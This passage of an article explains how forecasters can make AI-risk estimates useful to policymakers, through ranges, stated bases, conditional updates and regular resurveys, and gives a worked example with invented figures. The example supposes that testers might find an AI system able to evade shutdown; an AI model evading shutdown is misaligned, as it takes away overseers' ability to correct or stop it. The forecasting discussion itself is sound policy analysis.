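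With a range, the official can tell whether the exact figure matters. A range of 1% to 6% is precise enough for a measure that breaks even at 0.5%, but not for one that breaks even at 3%. She also needs to know the basis for the range, such as incident counts, a model or the judgement of a dozen people. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that policymakers find it very hard to rely on a "black box number" from strangers, and much easier to use an analyst's account of what drives the outcome.

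Finally, a forecaster should say what would change her estimate and report the estimate again at regular intervals. Karger's model for this regular reporting is the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has tracked expectations about the US economy since the 1960s.

An estimate that met all these conditions might read as follows (the figures are invented): "If governments add no safeguards to those in force in October 2026, there is a 2% chance that AI will kill at least a tenth of humanity before 2050. Our twelve forecasters relied mainly on judgement, and their answers ranged from 0.5% to 6%. We think there is a 10% chance that testers will find by 2030 that an AI system can evade shutdown. If they do, we would raise our estimate to 8%, and otherwise we would lower it to 1.3%."

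These figures are consistent, because 0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 1.3% is about 2%. If a measure would remove a tenth of the risk of a $100 trillion loss, the finding would justify spending up to $800 billion on it, compared with $130 billion if the testers found nothing.
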